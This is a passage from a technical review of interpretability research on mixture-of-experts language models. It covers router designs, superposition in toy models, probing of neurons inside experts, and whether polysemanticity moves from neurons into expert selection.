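Each expert has one subject, but each key responds to two unrelated subjects. Only the differences between the two row scores and between the two column scores affect selection, so the router distinguishes four subjects with two directions. If the subjects rarely occur together, this is superposition in the strict sense. It is also a combination code, because identifying the subject requires both the row and the column.

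Park and colleagues present evidence about composed experts, not individual keys. For each of several experts, they list the ten tokens with the highest routing weights. One expert responds to the names of US states and another to "Bay" in words such as "Bayesian". Some of the lists are less uniform than their labels suggest. The list for the expert labelled "Bay Areas" has three examples of "Bay" and seven of "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". The expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" responds to SO2 and CCl4 but also to the "F" in "Formula F1", so it may partly detect letters followed by numbers.

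Even a perfectly uniform list would describe only the tokens with the highest weights, and we can't infer from a few readable experts how many of the 262,144 are readable. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they show the automatically described experts only as qualitative examples and leave quantitative evaluation open.

They measured the effect of removing groups of experts. They assigned an expert to one of 14 exam domains if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. Removing the biology experts lowered accuracy on biology by 4.7 percentage points and changed accuracy in most other domains by less than two points. Removing the law experts lowered accuracy on law by only 0.8 points. The model scored about 35% on questions where guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

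The results for programming languages were clearer. Removing the Python experts from a model trained on code lowered the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points. The average drop for five other languages was 1.1 points.

The removal results are good evidence that Monet sorts experts by domain, which ordinary models do much less clearly. In OLMoE, no expert met the same criterion for any exam domain. But each removal covers tens of thousands of experts, and an expert assigned to biology could still respond to several unrelated features within biology, or respond less often to other subjects.

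The same groups could help test whether individual keys mark subjects. Monet has about 6,600 biology experts per selection, enough to fill about 13 rows of the grid. If these experts fill a few rows or columns, individual keys mark biology, but if they are scattered, the combination of row and column must mark it. The number of experts alone doesn't show which is the case.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Monet independently in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They trained several designs on records of chess games because board positions have known properties to look for. For each property, they found the hidden neuron that detected it best, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores. Monet's two versions scored 0.312 and 0.283, compared with 0.356 for an ordinary dense model and 0.424 for a standard mixture of eight experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that composed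 keys lowered Monet's scores by making the experts' weights depend on one another, but they didn't test this. The result is evidence against the idea that Monet's neurons are more monosemantic than those of a dense model. The study didn't test Monet's row and column keys either, so it doesn't show whether they are polysemantic.

### Selecting several experts at once

Choosing rows and columns separately can select unneeded experts when a token needs more than one. Suppose a token in the four-expert example concerns both chemistry and mathematics. The router has to keep both rows and both columns, so it also selects the experts for geography and law. If the two subjects are equally strong, all four experts get a weight of 0.25, so half of the total weight goes to absent subjects. A token equally about geography and law would get the same weights.

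Several heads can solve this problem, since one can select chemistry while another selects mathematics. Keeping only one row and one column per head would prevent all unwanted combinations. Monet lets the number of selected keys vary. It estimates a cut-off score from batch statistics, which avoids sorting the scores.

Shared keys also make it hard to change how much a single expert is used. Raising the score of row 1 to favour chemistry would also favour geography. Changing only one expert requires writing out the weights of the whole grid, which takes more memory and computation than Monet normally needs.

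*Interpretable by Construction*, a status report from 2026, describes an attempt to go further by training experts that resemble SAE latents. The project builds on Monet and an earlier design called PEER, in which every expert has a single hidden neuron. Its model routes tokens through pools of tiny experts, and the pools have come to specialise in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. According to the report, the individual experts have not yet been shown to be monosemantic. The experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs.

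The model can select up to 12 experts per layer for each token, so it could encode a concept as a combination of experts. A commenter on the report gives an example in which one expert alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and the two together mean "bird". The author proposes to look for such codes by comparing how often two experts are active together with how often they would be if they were selected independently.

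This test could miss the commenter's example. If a quarter of tokens concern dogs, a quarter cats, a quarter birds and a quarter none of these, each expert runs on half of the tokens and both run on a quarter, the same overlap as if they were independent. The test could also give a false positive, since experts for anatomy and diseases would run together more often than chance even if each had only one meaning. It would be more informative to compare the texts on which each expert runs alone with those on which both run.

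### Similarity to anchor vectors

Another approach keeps the number of experts modest and gives each a reference vector that researchers can inspect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, call these vectors anchors. Their router scores expert $i$ by the cosine similarity between its anchor $a_i$ and the token's activation:

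$$h_i = \tau\, \frac{a_i \cdot x}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the most similar experts. Each layer has 256 experts, and the router selects four.

Dividing by the length of $x$ doesn't affect which experts run, but dividing by the length of the anchor prevents an expert from being selected just because its anchor is long. Selection is therefore the same as in a linear router whose rows all have length 1, with at most 255 independent directions. An anchor halfway between the directions for injuries and electronic components would score highly for both, just as a row of an ordinary router would.

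Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that their router is easier to inspect because researchers can trace each choice to a similarity score between a token and an anchor. But researchers can also compare the rows of an ordinary router with an activation, so the advantage is smaller than it may seem. The similarity score also doesn't explain what the anchor represents.

Their example sentence about a film released in December 1995 illustrates this. In the first layer, "film" goes mainly to an expert whose most typical tokens include "film" and "movie", and "December" goes to an expert for month names. But "positive" also goes to the month expert, with a weight of 0.19, and the main expert for "1995" has "Tri", "cost" and "red" among its most typical tokens. These last two choices are hard to explain, even though their similarity scores are just as easy to trace.

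The comparison with a linear router is more useful than the examples. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained both kinds of router with the same settings and asked three language models to rate the experts from 1 to 10. For each expert, the judges saw the ten tokens most strongly associated with it. They rated 2,041 of the 2,048 experts in one pair of models, leaving out only those that received no tokens:

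| Judge | Anchor router | Linear router |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | 7.20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.86 | 6.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The judges classified 44% to 54% of experts as syntactic, meaning they specialise in punctuation, suffixes or function words such as "the" and "of". They classified 18% to 37% as specialising in a topic and 18% to 32% as mixed. These proportions didn't differ significantly between the two routers, so anchors aren't the reason syntactic experts are common.

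This finding also means that an expert with a high rating may not represent a concept, because an expert for commas can look coherent too. The judges saw only ten isolated tokens per expert, so they couldn't tell whether an expert responds to a token only in certain contexts, or which other inputs lead the router to select it. When they saw 50 tokens per expert in other training runs, they no longer agreed on which router had the more coherent experts.

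Automatic measures predicted the judges' ratings poorly. One score, based on how similar an expert's tokens are in a separate embedding model, explained less than 2% of the variation in the ratings. Another, based on how concentrated an expert's vocabulary is, explained up to 12%. The anchor router's experts were somewhat more specialised by this second measure, but this result too concerns which tokens they receive, not whether those tokens share a meaning.

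### Geometric routing and the two senses of "bank"

The same two researchers applied cosine routing to much smaller experts in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. The model has eight layers of 1,024 experts, or 8,192 in total. Its router compresses the activation from 1,024 numbers to 64 with a matrix $P$, then compares the result with a vector $c_i$ for each expert, called a centroid. Leaving out factors that are the same for every expert, the logit is

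$$h_i = c_i \cdot (Px) = (P^{\top} c_i) \cdot x$$

This is a low-rank linear router, like those Wong and colleagues studied. It selects among 1,024 experts but can respond to $x$ along at most 64 directions.

The paper calls its experts "monosemantic by construction" because each is a single neuron, which reads $x$ along one direction and writes to the residual stream along another. But one direction can respond to several unrelated features, as the opening example of two neurons and two features showed. The paper's own inspection also contradicts the claim. Ternovtsii and Bilak examined the ten words that each expert's output promotes most and found that about 15% of experts clearly specialise in one category, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after". They describe about 65% as moderately polysemantic. The rest either convert one kind of content into another or handle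 frequent tokens and fragments.

This inspection covers only what the experts write. The centroid that selects an expert is separate from the direction the expert reads and the direction it writes, so an expert could promote words from one category and still run on unrelated inputs.

In the best-known example of selection, Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the experts selected for the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". In this version of the model, a layer selects four experts and then updates the activation in each of three rounds. The paper reports that the two paths diverge by 86%. This is the figure for each of the first two rounds, in which the two uses of "bank" select seven different experts between them and share one. In the third round they share two of six, so the divergence falls to 67%.

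The example shows that context can change which experts run for the same word, as it does for "apple" in gpt-oss-20b, which has an ordinary router. It doesn't show that the word's meaning causes the change. Two texts about river banks might also activate different experts if the surrounding words differed, and the paper doesn't make that comparison. Random selection would be a poor baseline for this purpose, because two random sets of four out of 1,024 experts have only about a 1.6% chance of sharing any. The two senses of "bank" therefore share more experts than chance predicts.

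Ternovtsii and Bilak also blocked individual experts. Blocking one associated with time lowered the probability of time-related words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with places lowered the probability of place-related words by 23.2%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. As a control, they blocked random experts and saw no change, but this control is weak because a random expert would rarely have run even without blocking. The results show that some experts affect the words their labels describe, but don't rule out other roles for those experts.

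### Routing by expected sparsity

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X so that its router selects the experts it predicts will have the fewest active neurons, rather than experts that match the token's content. They reason that neurons are easier to interpret when a layer has many of them and only a few respond to each token.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of routing, so MoE-X estimates the number from the experts' weights. For expert $j$, let $\mu_j$ be the average of its neurons' input weight vectors, and let $v_j$ contain the variance of the weights for each coordinate of $x$. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the expected share of active neurons is

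$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j \cdot x}{\sqrt{v_j \cdot x^2}}\right)$$

where $x^2$ means that each coordinate is squared and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A ratio of zero predicts that half of the neurons will be active, and a ratio of −1 predicts about 16%. The router selects the two experts, out of eight, with the lowest ratios. These estimates ranked experts well, with a correlation beyond −0.95 between the router's scores and the actual number of active neurons.

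Nothing in this kind of router's design restricts an expert to a single subject. The numerator is a dot product, so any feature that points away from an expert's average weight vector makes that expert more likely to run. Unrelated features can therefore activate the same expert.

The benefit for the neurons comes mostly from the ReLU activations that Yang and colleagues also gave the experts, which set negative values to zero. On chess, they measured how well the hidden neurons could reconstruct the board. The standard mixture of experts scored 0.734. Changing only the router raised this to 0.740, changing only the activations raised it to 0.829, and changing both raised it to 0.840. Without ReLU, the router change slightly lowered the average F1 for individual board properties, from 0.424 to 0.404. Yang and colleagues also show that the input weights of four of the eight experts form visible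 clusters, but they don't measure whether the tokens routed to the same expert have anything in common.

### What interpretable designs cost

The designs differ widely in the number of experts and in how much they give up in performance:

| Design | Experts per layer | Independent routing directions | Experts selected ($k$) | Evidence about selection | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
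| Monet | 262,144 | at most 1,022 per head | varies, 6 to 12 heads | example tokens, removal of groups | 0.6 to 1.0 points lower average accuracy than a dense model, in the better version without examples in the prompt |
| Anchor routing | 256 | at most 255 | 4 | ratings of nearly all experts in one pair of models | perplexity from 0.4% lower to 1.0% higher than with a linear router |
| Geometric routing | 1,024 | at most 64 | 12, at once or in three rounds | "bank", blocking of experts | perplexity 3.6% higher than with a linear router |
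| MoE-X | 8 | not comparable, since scores are non-linear | 2 | match with expected sparsity, none on meaning | perplexity on web text from 4% lower to 6% higher than a standard mixture |

Only the anchor experiments both rated nearly every expert and compared the ratings with those for an ordinary router. They found no significant improvement. Inspecting all 8,192 experts in the geometric model is also more informative than showing a few chosen examples, but it describes the experts' outputs rather than their selection.

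One objection to Monet and similar designs is that they use more experts than the compute-optimal number, which gives the lowest error for a given amount of training computation. Monet's results fit this objection. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model used 8% more computation and had 9% more parameters than the dense model it was compared with, but its average accuracy with five examples in the prompt was 0.8 points lower. To handle so many experts efficiently, Monet computes all the input and output halves for every token and then sets most of their weights to zero, so it gives up the usual saving from sparse routing. Without reusing each selection for four layers, it would have needed 29% more computation than the dense model.

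The results for the geometric design are less clear. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared it with dense models on Wikipedia text. It reached a perplexity of 33.93, slightly better than the 34.49 of a dense model with the same computation per token. A dense model with the same number of parameters reached 29.36, but its feed-forward layers did about 93 times as much computation. Neither comparison shows which number of experts is best, because that would require varying the number while keeping training computation fixed.

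The anchor experiments come closer to such a test. With four experts of the same size selected per token, doubling the number of experts from 128 to 256 lowered perplexity from 12.75 to 12.57 under one training schedule and from 12.67 to 12.52 under another. More experts helped at this small scale, but Monet has about a thousand times as many experts as the 256-expert model. The router also needs more parameters as the number of experts grows. In the geometric model, an ordinary linear router for 1,024 experts per layer would account for about 10% of all parameters. Compressing the activation to 64 numbers cuts the router's parameters by about 80%, but leaves fewer directions for keeping unrelated features apart.

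## Whether polysemanticity has only been moved

The designs described so far try to make each expert's selection easier to interpret. Earlier, in 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that the neurons inside mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition than those in dense models, because not every neuron runs on every token. Later experiments give this some support. But if the router still selects the same expert for unrelated reasons, sparse routing may have made neurons less polysemantic only by moving the polysemanticity into the choice of experts.

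### Why running fewer neurons might reduce superposition

Suppose a neuron responds to two unrelated features, each present on 1% of tokens. A dense model computes every neuron on every token, so replacing this neuron with two dedicated ones would double the computation it requires. In a model that computed only the active neurons, the shared neuron would run on about 2% of tokens and each dedicated neuron on 1%, so splitting it would add almost no computation. The small increase would come from the one token in 10,000 that has both features, where the shared neuron would have mixed them together anyway.

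Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was unlikely to be the best strategy in such a model. They regarded this as an optimistic limit, since real mixture-of-experts models can only switch neurons on and off in whole blocks. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, an expert runs on about one token in eight. If a feature occurs on one token in 10,000 and the router sends all of those tokens to one expert, a neuron dedicated to the feature in that expert would run about 1,250 times for each useful activation, compared with 10,000 times in a dense model. Sharing the neuron with other rare features would still save a lot of computation. By this argument, experts should have less superposition than a dense model, but still some.

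### Toy models with several experts

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea in small networks trained on artificial data. Each input is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero when features are sparse. An expert compresses the list to $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$\hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\left((W^e)^{\top} W^e x + b^e\right)$$

Column $i$ of $W^e$ is the direction that expert $e$ gives to feature $i$. Its length is near 1 if the expert represents the feature and near 0 if the expert ignores it. The sum of all squared entries, written $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$, therefore roughly counts the features in the expert. Dividing by $m$ gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. For a whole model they use

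$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{e} p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $p_e$ measures how much the model uses expert $e$.

Each model was given 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense model had the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the same 20 dimensions were split among 4, 10 and then 20 experts, and the mixtures tended to stay near one feature per dimension.

The three mixtures select 1, 2 and 5 experts, which is always between a fifth and a quarter of the total. The comparison therefore shows an effect of more and smaller experts, although the paper's abstract attributes it to sparser routing. The formula may exaggerate this effect. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the model uses the expert and as the expert's average weight after selection. Probabilities would add up to $k$, so dividing by $k$ would give an ordinary average. Weights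 add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ would lower the second and third results by factors of 2 and 5 even if all the experts packed their features equally tightly.

Part of the reduction comes from representing fewer features. In a smaller example with 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented ten features, while three experts with two dimensions each together represented eight. The dense model also reconstructed its inputs better. In the runs with 100 features, the dense model's loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08 at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

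That comparison puts the mixtures at a disadvantage, because all the models have the same total size. The mixture with four experts uses only five of its 20 dimensions on any input, while the dense model uses all 20. Elhage and colleagues' argument concerns models that do equal amounts of computation. Chaudhari and colleagues also trained even smaller models that meet this condition, with two or three features and one active expert. In these models, the average loss fell as the number of experts increased. As a feature became rarer or more important, the dense versions switched abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own direction and overlapping it with others. With several experts the changes were more gradual, and most experts had less overlap.

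These results concern only superposition. The hidden activations in the toy experts don't pass through a non-linear function, so rotating them doesn't change the reconstruction. The experts therefore have no natural axes, and we can't tell from the experiments whether individual neurons would be polysemantic.

### Which features an expert represents cleanly

Chaudhari and colleagues then asked whether the features that select an expert are the ones it represents without much overlap. Under top-1 routing, a feature that occurs alone selects the same expert at any strength, because the inputs for each expert form a cone. They trained 100 models with ordinary random router weights and 100 in which the router initially assigned specific features to each expert. Each model had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions. The table sorts the 1,000 experts of each kind by how many features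 they represent cleanly, and gives how often the router selects them when only those features are present:

| Clean features in the expert | Experts, random start | Selected, random start | Experts, assigned start | Selected, assigned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | not applicable | 335 | not applicable |
| 1 | 387 | 67% | 382 | 100% |
| 2 | 138 | 96% | 227 | 100% |
| 3 | 13 | 100% | 47 | 100% |
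| 4 | 1 | 100% | 8 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | not applicable | 1 | 100% |

Most of these experts run on about 10% of ordinary inputs, so the link between selection and clean representation is strong. The link also seems to be causal, since changing the initial router changed which features were represented cleanly. In a separate run with 20 features, Chaudhari and colleagues randomly assigned five features to each expert, and each expert cleanly represented only the most important one or more of its five.

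However, the experts represent few features cleanly. In the table, each expert has ten dimensions but represents an average of only 0.7 features cleanly with a random start and 1.0 with an assigned start. The rest of its capacity goes to overlapping features.

The toy features are also independent of one another, so any two of them are unrelated. With the assigned start, 283 of the 1,000 experts represent at least two features cleanly, and each of those features selects its expert when it occurs alone. Selection of these experts is therefore polysemantic, even though they represent the features cleanly. Chaudhari and colleagues would call them specialised, because their definition doesn't require the features to have anything in common.

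### One expert for every set of features

The top-1 model mentioned earlier, in which Chaudhari and colleagues dedicate one expert to each combination of active features, avoids superposition entirely. If at most $a$ features are ever active together and each expert has at least $a$ hidden dimensions, each expert can give every feature in its set of $a$ a separate dimension. A router that detects which features are active can then send the input to an expert that reconstructs it perfectly.

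With 20 features and three active at a time, this takes

$$\binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140$$

experts. Each feature appears in 171 of them. If every expert has three dimensions, the model stores 3,420 in total and runs three. A dense layer with 20 dimensions would also avoid superposition, so all this duplication saves only 17 dimensions of computation per input, and choosing the expert costs more than that. Scoring 1,140 experts takes 22,800 multiplications, compared with 800 for the whole dense layer. Larger experts would reduce the number required, because an expert with six dimensions covers 20 different sets of three. But the approach is hopeless at the scale of a language model. Choosing 64 active latents from the 131,072 in the SAEs for gpt-oss-20b gives about $10^{238}$ sets.

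The router that Chaudhari and colleagues specify gives a score of 1 to the expert whose set matches exactly and 0 to all others, which no linear map can do. But a linear router can still choose a suitable expert. If each expert's row is the sum of the directions of its three features, its logit is the total strength of those features. When the active features have strengths 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the right expert's logit is 1.6. The next highest is 1.4, for experts that have the two strongest features and an absent one. The right expert always has the highest logit, by a margin equal to the strength of the weakest active feature. If only two features are active, 18 experts tie for the highest logit, but all of them contain both features, so any of them is suitable.

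This works because the toy router receives a list in which every feature has its own coordinate. Its 20 features affect selection along 19 independent directions, so the router does almost no compression either. A real router reads a residual stream in which features already overlap. Suppose an absent feature's direction has a dot product of 0.15 with the directions of the two strongest features in the example. The router then reads the absent feature at 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.21, slightly above the weakest active feature. The rival expert now scores 1.61, so the router selects it and the model loses a feature that was present.

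In Chaudhari and colleagues' terms, the mixture replaces compression through superposition with selection through routing. Its experts no longer have to separate overlapping features, but the router has to determine which features are active before any expert runs. This moves a decoding problem into the router without making selection polysemantic, because when exactly three features are active, each expert runs for only one combination of them. To tell from the selection whether a particular feature is active, one would have to check whether any of 171 experts was selected.

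### Neurons inside trained experts

The best evidence from trained language models is about neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared six mixture-of-experts models with dense models that run a similar number of parameters per token. They tested 58 concepts, such as verbs, fractions in LaTeX, function definitions in code and tokens made only of digits. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves and trained a logistic regression to detect the concept from 1, 2, 4 and up to 64 of them. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept well, that neuron may be dedicated to it.

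In the mixture-of-experts models, they ran this test on each expert separately, using only the tokens the router sent to it. For each concept, they reported the F1 score of the best layer, or of the best expert in the mixture-of-experts models.

The mixtures scored higher on average in every comparison, and their advantage was largest for single neurons. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts, where average scores range from roughly 0.8 to 1, so the advantage for single neurons is unlikely to be much more than 0.2. In the chess models of Yang and colleagues, the neurons of a standard mixture also detected board properties better than those of a dense model.

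Taking the best expert gives the mixtures many more chances to score well. The table shows how many candidates the search had in each model, counting every expert in every layer for the mixtures and every layer for the dense models:

| Mixture | Experts selected | Share of experts selected | Candidates | Dense model | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6% | 6,144 | Qwen3-4B | 36 |
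| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 6% | 3,055 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 9% | 1,848 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 768 | Ministral-3-3B | 26 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 256 | Pythia-12B | 36 |

An OLMoE expert receives about 625 of the 5,000 tokens on average, and Herbst and colleagues set aside a quarter of them, about 156, for testing. Suppose every probe in both models has a true accuracy of 80%. If the errors are independent, the best of 1,024 probes tested on 156 tokens each would score about 90% by luck, while the best of 16 probes tested on 1,250 tokens each would score about 82%. Herbst and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose the best expert, so some of the advantage may come from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

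They also report that neurons are cleaner in models with sparser routing. But in these six models, the number of candidates rises steadily as the share of experts selected falls, so searching through more candidates could produce the same trend.

Restricting the test to an expert's own tokens causes a different problem. If 90% of the tokens that an expert receives from the sample are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" has an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the classes, but they acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. A high score could therefore mean that the router separated verbs from other words before the expert ran, which is close to the claim in the relocation argument.

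Better controls are possible without training new models. One could choose the best expert on one part of the data and score it on another, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. One could also test the dense model's neurons on the same tokens that each expert received. If the dense neurons then did as well as the expert's, the router's filtering would explain the difference. Even with these controls, a neuron that detects verbs well could respond to other things that are rare in the sample.

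Trained mixtures may also have less superposition because they represent fewer features. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture with five layers and equal active parameters, then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with a single list of latents. Of these latents, 3,226 belonged mainly to the dense model, 910 belonged mainly to the mixture and 18,940 were shared.

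The dense model had about 12% more latents than the mixture, including the shared ones. This difference is uncertain, because some latents classed as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models, and nobody checked what the latents mean. The latents specific to the mixture were active more often than the shared ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the mixture's features as more specialised.

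### The case for relocation

Herbst and colleagues infer from clean neurons that whole experts should be interpretable. Their argument also assumes that the router activates each expert only for a coherent family of inputs, for which they rely on earlier studies of routing. Lasy and colleagues used clustering to count about 11 subjects among an expert's 20 main latents, which casts doubt on this assumption. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow, as a small example shows.

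Take four features: anatomy, surgery, diodes and resistors. A dense layer has two neurons, each of which responds to two of the features. A mixture has two experts with two neurons each and selects one expert per token, so it also runs two neurons at a time. It can divide the features in different ways:

| Layer | Features that share a neuron | Features that share an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | anatomy with diodes, surgery with resistors | no experts |
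| Mixture divided at random | none | anatomy with diodes, surgery with resistors |
| Mixture divided by subject | none | anatomy with surgery, diodes with resistors |

In the randomly divided mixture, the pairs of features that shared a neuron now share an expert, so polysemanticity has moved from neurons to experts. The mixture divided by subject has equally clean neurons, but it selects each expert for related features, so probing the neurons can't distinguish the two mixtures. In designs with several stages of selection, polysemanticity could also move elsewhere, such as to the row and column keys from which Monet composes its experts.

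### The case against relocation

The theory does not require the amount of polysemanticity to stay the same, although the word "moved" suggests that it would. If the mixture above had four experts with one neuron each, every neuron and every expert would handle a single feature. The model would have as many neurons in total as the other two mixtures but run fewer of them per token.

The toy models do have a quantity that stays roughly constant, but it is capacity. Chaudhari and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, following Elhage and colleagues:

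$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the feature's direction and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction rescaled to length 1. A feature that has a dimension to itself gets $D_i = 1$. If two features share one dimension with weights 1 and −1, each gets ½, so the sum is still 1. Chaudhari and colleagues found that these values add up to about the number of dimensions in both dense models and mixtures. A fixed capacity can therefore hold a few separate features or many overlapping ones, and we can't tell which from the total.

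Polysemantic selection may also have a separate cause. The residual stream already holds features in superposition when the router reads it, and Ye and colleagues stress that the router reads only a small part of the stream. A router could therefore respond to unrelated features whether the neurons in its experts were monosemantic or polysemantic. Polysemantic selection would then be an additional effect, and making the neurons more polysemantic again wouldn't remove it.

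A bundle of unrelated triggers may also be harmless to the model. If an expert uses different neurons for injuries and for electronic components, as the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest for broader domains, it works like two smaller experts that the router always runs together. Half of its neurons are idle on any given token, which wastes some computation but causes no interference. Labelling the expert by the tokens the router sends to it would still be misleading. Whether the bundle matters therefore depends on whether one wants to explain the neurons' computation or the router's choices.

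### What "moved" would have to mean

We can test the claim that polysemanticity has only moved from neurons to the selection of experts by comparing mixtures that have different numbers of experts but the same number of parameters. A dense layer can't be used in this comparison because it doesn't select experts. If the claim is right, then as the number of experts grows, neurons should become less polysemantic and the selection of experts more so, because the unrelated features that stop sharing neurons start sharing experts instead.

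The cluster counts of Lasy and colleagues don't provide such a comparison. They are nearly the same for gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, and OLMoE, which has 64, but these models differ in many other ways.

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) describes a series of models that could serve as a template for a controlled comparison of polysemanticity. The models have 64, 128, 256 or 512 experts and select 4, 8, 16 or 32 of them, respectively. The experts shrink as their number grows, so total and active parameters stay approximately fixed. In the larger of two model sizes, the loss was lowest with 128 experts, 1.04% higher with 64 and 0.58% higher with 512. Differences in polysemanticity between such models would therefore be unlikely to come from large differences in how well they predict text.

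If each expert has $s$ parameters, the layer has $Ns$ in total and runs $ks$. Fixing both numbers also fixes the fraction of experts selected, which is one sixteenth throughout this series. This makes the selection scores easier to compare, because with balanced load every expert runs on that same fraction of tokens. But such a series can't test whether sparser routing makes neurons less polysemantic. Testing that would require a second series that keeps the active parameters fixed and lets the total grow.

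Comparing neurons with selections also requires a common scale. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) scores a neuron by the share of its activation energy that comes from the cluster of inputs in which it specialises. Its synthetic data has 50 clusters, so a neuron that responded equally to all of them would score 0.02, and one that responded to only one would score 1. Experts could be scored in a similar way by grouping the features in the router's input by subject, removing one group at a time and counting the tokens on which the router stops selecting the expert. The expert's score would be the share of these tokens that belongs to the largest group.

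All models in the series should use the same subject groups, since a finer division would make every unit look more polysemantic. Shuffling the features among neurons and among experts would show what scores to expect by chance. Repeating the analysis with features grouped by their effect on the model's output would also help, because an expert that completes words split across tokens looks mixed only when its inputs are sorted by subject.

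Each neuron should get two polysemanticity scores, one on the tokens that the router sends to its expert and one on all tokens. The second requires running every expert on every token, which takes a lot of compute but is possible after training. Suppose a neuron responds to both French and LaTeX, but its expert receives only French. The neuron would look monosemantic on the first score and polysemantic on the second. Routing would mask the neuron's polysemanticity, and the selection of the expert could still be coherent.

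The possible results would have different meanings:

| Neurons, as experts increase | Selection, as experts increase | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| less polysemantic | more polysemantic | consistent with relocation |
| less polysemantic | unchanged | less polysemanticity overall, with a separate cause for what remains in selection |
| less polysemantic | less polysemantic | reduction at both levels, if the model still represents as many features |
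| unchanged | more polysemantic | a new problem in the router, with no gain inside the experts |

The condition about the number of features matters because a model could become less polysemantic by dropping rare features. Training SAEs of the same size on each model's residual stream would give a rough check of whether this had happened.

Even opposite trends wouldn't prove that one change caused the other. One could check whether pairs of unrelated features that share a neuron in the model with 64 experts share an expert but no neuron in the model with 512. If polysemanticity moved, this should happen more often than for equally common pairs that never shared a neuron. A more direct test would add a training penalty for sending unrelated features to the same expert. If polysemanticity had only moved, the penalty should push it back into the neurons or raise the loss. If expert selection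 became coherent and neither happened, it would have been unnecessary for unrelated features to share an expert.
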